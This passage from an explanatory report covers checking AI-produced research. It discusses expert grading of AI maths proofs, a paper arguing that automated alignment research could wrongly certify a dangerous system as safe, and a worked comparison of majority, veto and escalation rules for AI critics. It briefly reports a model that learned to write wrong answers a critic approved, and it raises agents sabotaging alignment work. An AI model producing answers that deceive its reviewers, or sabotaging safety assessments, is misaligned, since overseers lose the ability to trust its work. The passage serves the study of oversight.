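The experts didn't always agree either. Five mathematicians graded an answer that relied on "standard comparison theorems" for an important step. Four thought the step was familiar enough to leave unexplained, and the fifth thought it was too loose. They still disagreed after debating it. A majority vote would have accepted the proof and a one-person veto would have rejected it, but neither rule would have added the missing explanation. Feng and colleagues instead published a solution from another run of the agent.

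Experts can grade only a limited amount of this work. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), eleven mathematicians released ten small results from their current research in February 2026 as a test for AI systems. Experts judged about five of an OpenAI model's proofs correct, and a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's. OpenAI later released 722 manuscripts from one of its models at once, and about half of them were unverified.

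### Research that is hard to check

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), is about alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Mathematicians agree on what a proof is, but experts in this field can't rely on that kind of agreement. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues work at the UK's AI Security Institute, and one of them, Geoffrey Irving, co-wrote the 2018 debate proposal.

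One plan is to have each generation of AI agents study whether the next is safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage the work, this research could convince everyone that a dangerous system is safe, because it depends on judgments that have no clear standard and that people get systematically wrong. For example, researchers can't safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm, so they have to judge how much milder tests reveal about what it would do.

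The reviewers may also combine sound results wrongly. Suppose ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the new system is safe as if it isn't. If the results are independent, they turn even odds into odds of 1,024 to 1 (2¹⁰) that the system is safe. If all ten in effect repeat one observation, the odds are only 2 to 1. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all assume the same theory of how agents behave. Even if every paper were carefully done and every reviewer approved it, the overall conclusion would still be far too confident.

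Human researchers make such mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance, the ether, until experiments and then Einstein's theory of relativity led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues expect the errors of AI researchers to be harder to notice, for several reasons. Training an agent to win human approval removes only the errors that people notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for, or use arguments that no human can follow. Their errors may be more alike than those of human researchers because they share weights and training data. They can also produce more papers than anyone has time to read.

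Kirchner and colleagues' author model gives some support to the first reason, since it learned to write wrong answers that a critic approved. The rest of the argument is mostly a prediction. Bowkis and colleagues don't measure whether AI-written research contains more hidden errors than human research, and hidden errors are by definition hard to count.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that in fields such as physics, where experiments are safe to repeat, researchers usually correct mistakes as they build on earlier results. In alignment, they argue, people might discover a mistake only after releasing a dangerous system. They also question the hope, which they trace to an interview with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, that training on many tasks with checkable answers will improve agents' judgment on tasks without such answers. The improvement may not carry over, they say, and nobody can confirm that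 it has without some way to grade the harder tasks.

Debate might help, but each step in the prime-counting example follows strictly from the last, while a safety assessment combines many uncertain results that may depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues think existing forms of debate have no good way to account for that. They suggest practising on questions whose answers the researchers know but the agents and reviewers don't. For example, people without specialist training could review work that specialists can grade, or agents could continue research projects whose results came out after the agents were trained.

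### Majority, veto or escalation

When reviewers disagree, or when a mistake would be serious, a harness can escalate the work to a test or a person instead of counting votes. To compare these rules, consider the three critics from the start of this section reviewing 100 attempts, 40 of them correct. Twelve of the 60 wrong attempts have faults that none of the critics can see. Suppose the person always judges correctly, and the test passes all correct work and catches 90 per cent of wrong work, including faults the critics can't see.

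| Rule | Right work accepted (of 40) | Wrong work accepted (of 60) | Attempts escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| One critic decides | 36 | 18 | 0 |
| Majority of three | 39 | 14 | 0 |
| Any one critic can veto | 29 | 12 | 0 |
| A person decides when the critics disagree | 40 | 12 | 27 |
| A test checks everything the majority approves | 39 | 1 | 53 |

The veto accepts two fewer wrong attempts than the majority vote but rejects ten more right ones. If the critics' mistakes were independent, the veto would accept only about two wrong attempts in all. A veto rejects less correct work when the critic has to name a specific fault, because the author can show that the fault isn't there.

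Asking a person to settle disagreements keeps nearly all the correct work, but it doesn't catch any of the 12 hidden faults, because the critics never disagree about them. The test catches most of them because it is also run on work the critics approved. Without the test, a person would have to read all 53 approved attempts to look for the faults. If that person had the same blind spot as the critics, as Bowkis and colleagues fear, they would still miss all 12.

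A developer who can't check everything can give a specialist a random sample of the unanimous verdicts. In this example, the critics unanimously approve 41 attempts, 12 of them wrong, so a sample of ten has at least a 97 per cent chance of including a wrong one. That won't find all 12, but it will show that the critics share a blind spot. The specialist should also sample unanimous rejections, because without that check the real flaw that Agarwal's reviewers threw out would have gone unnoticed.
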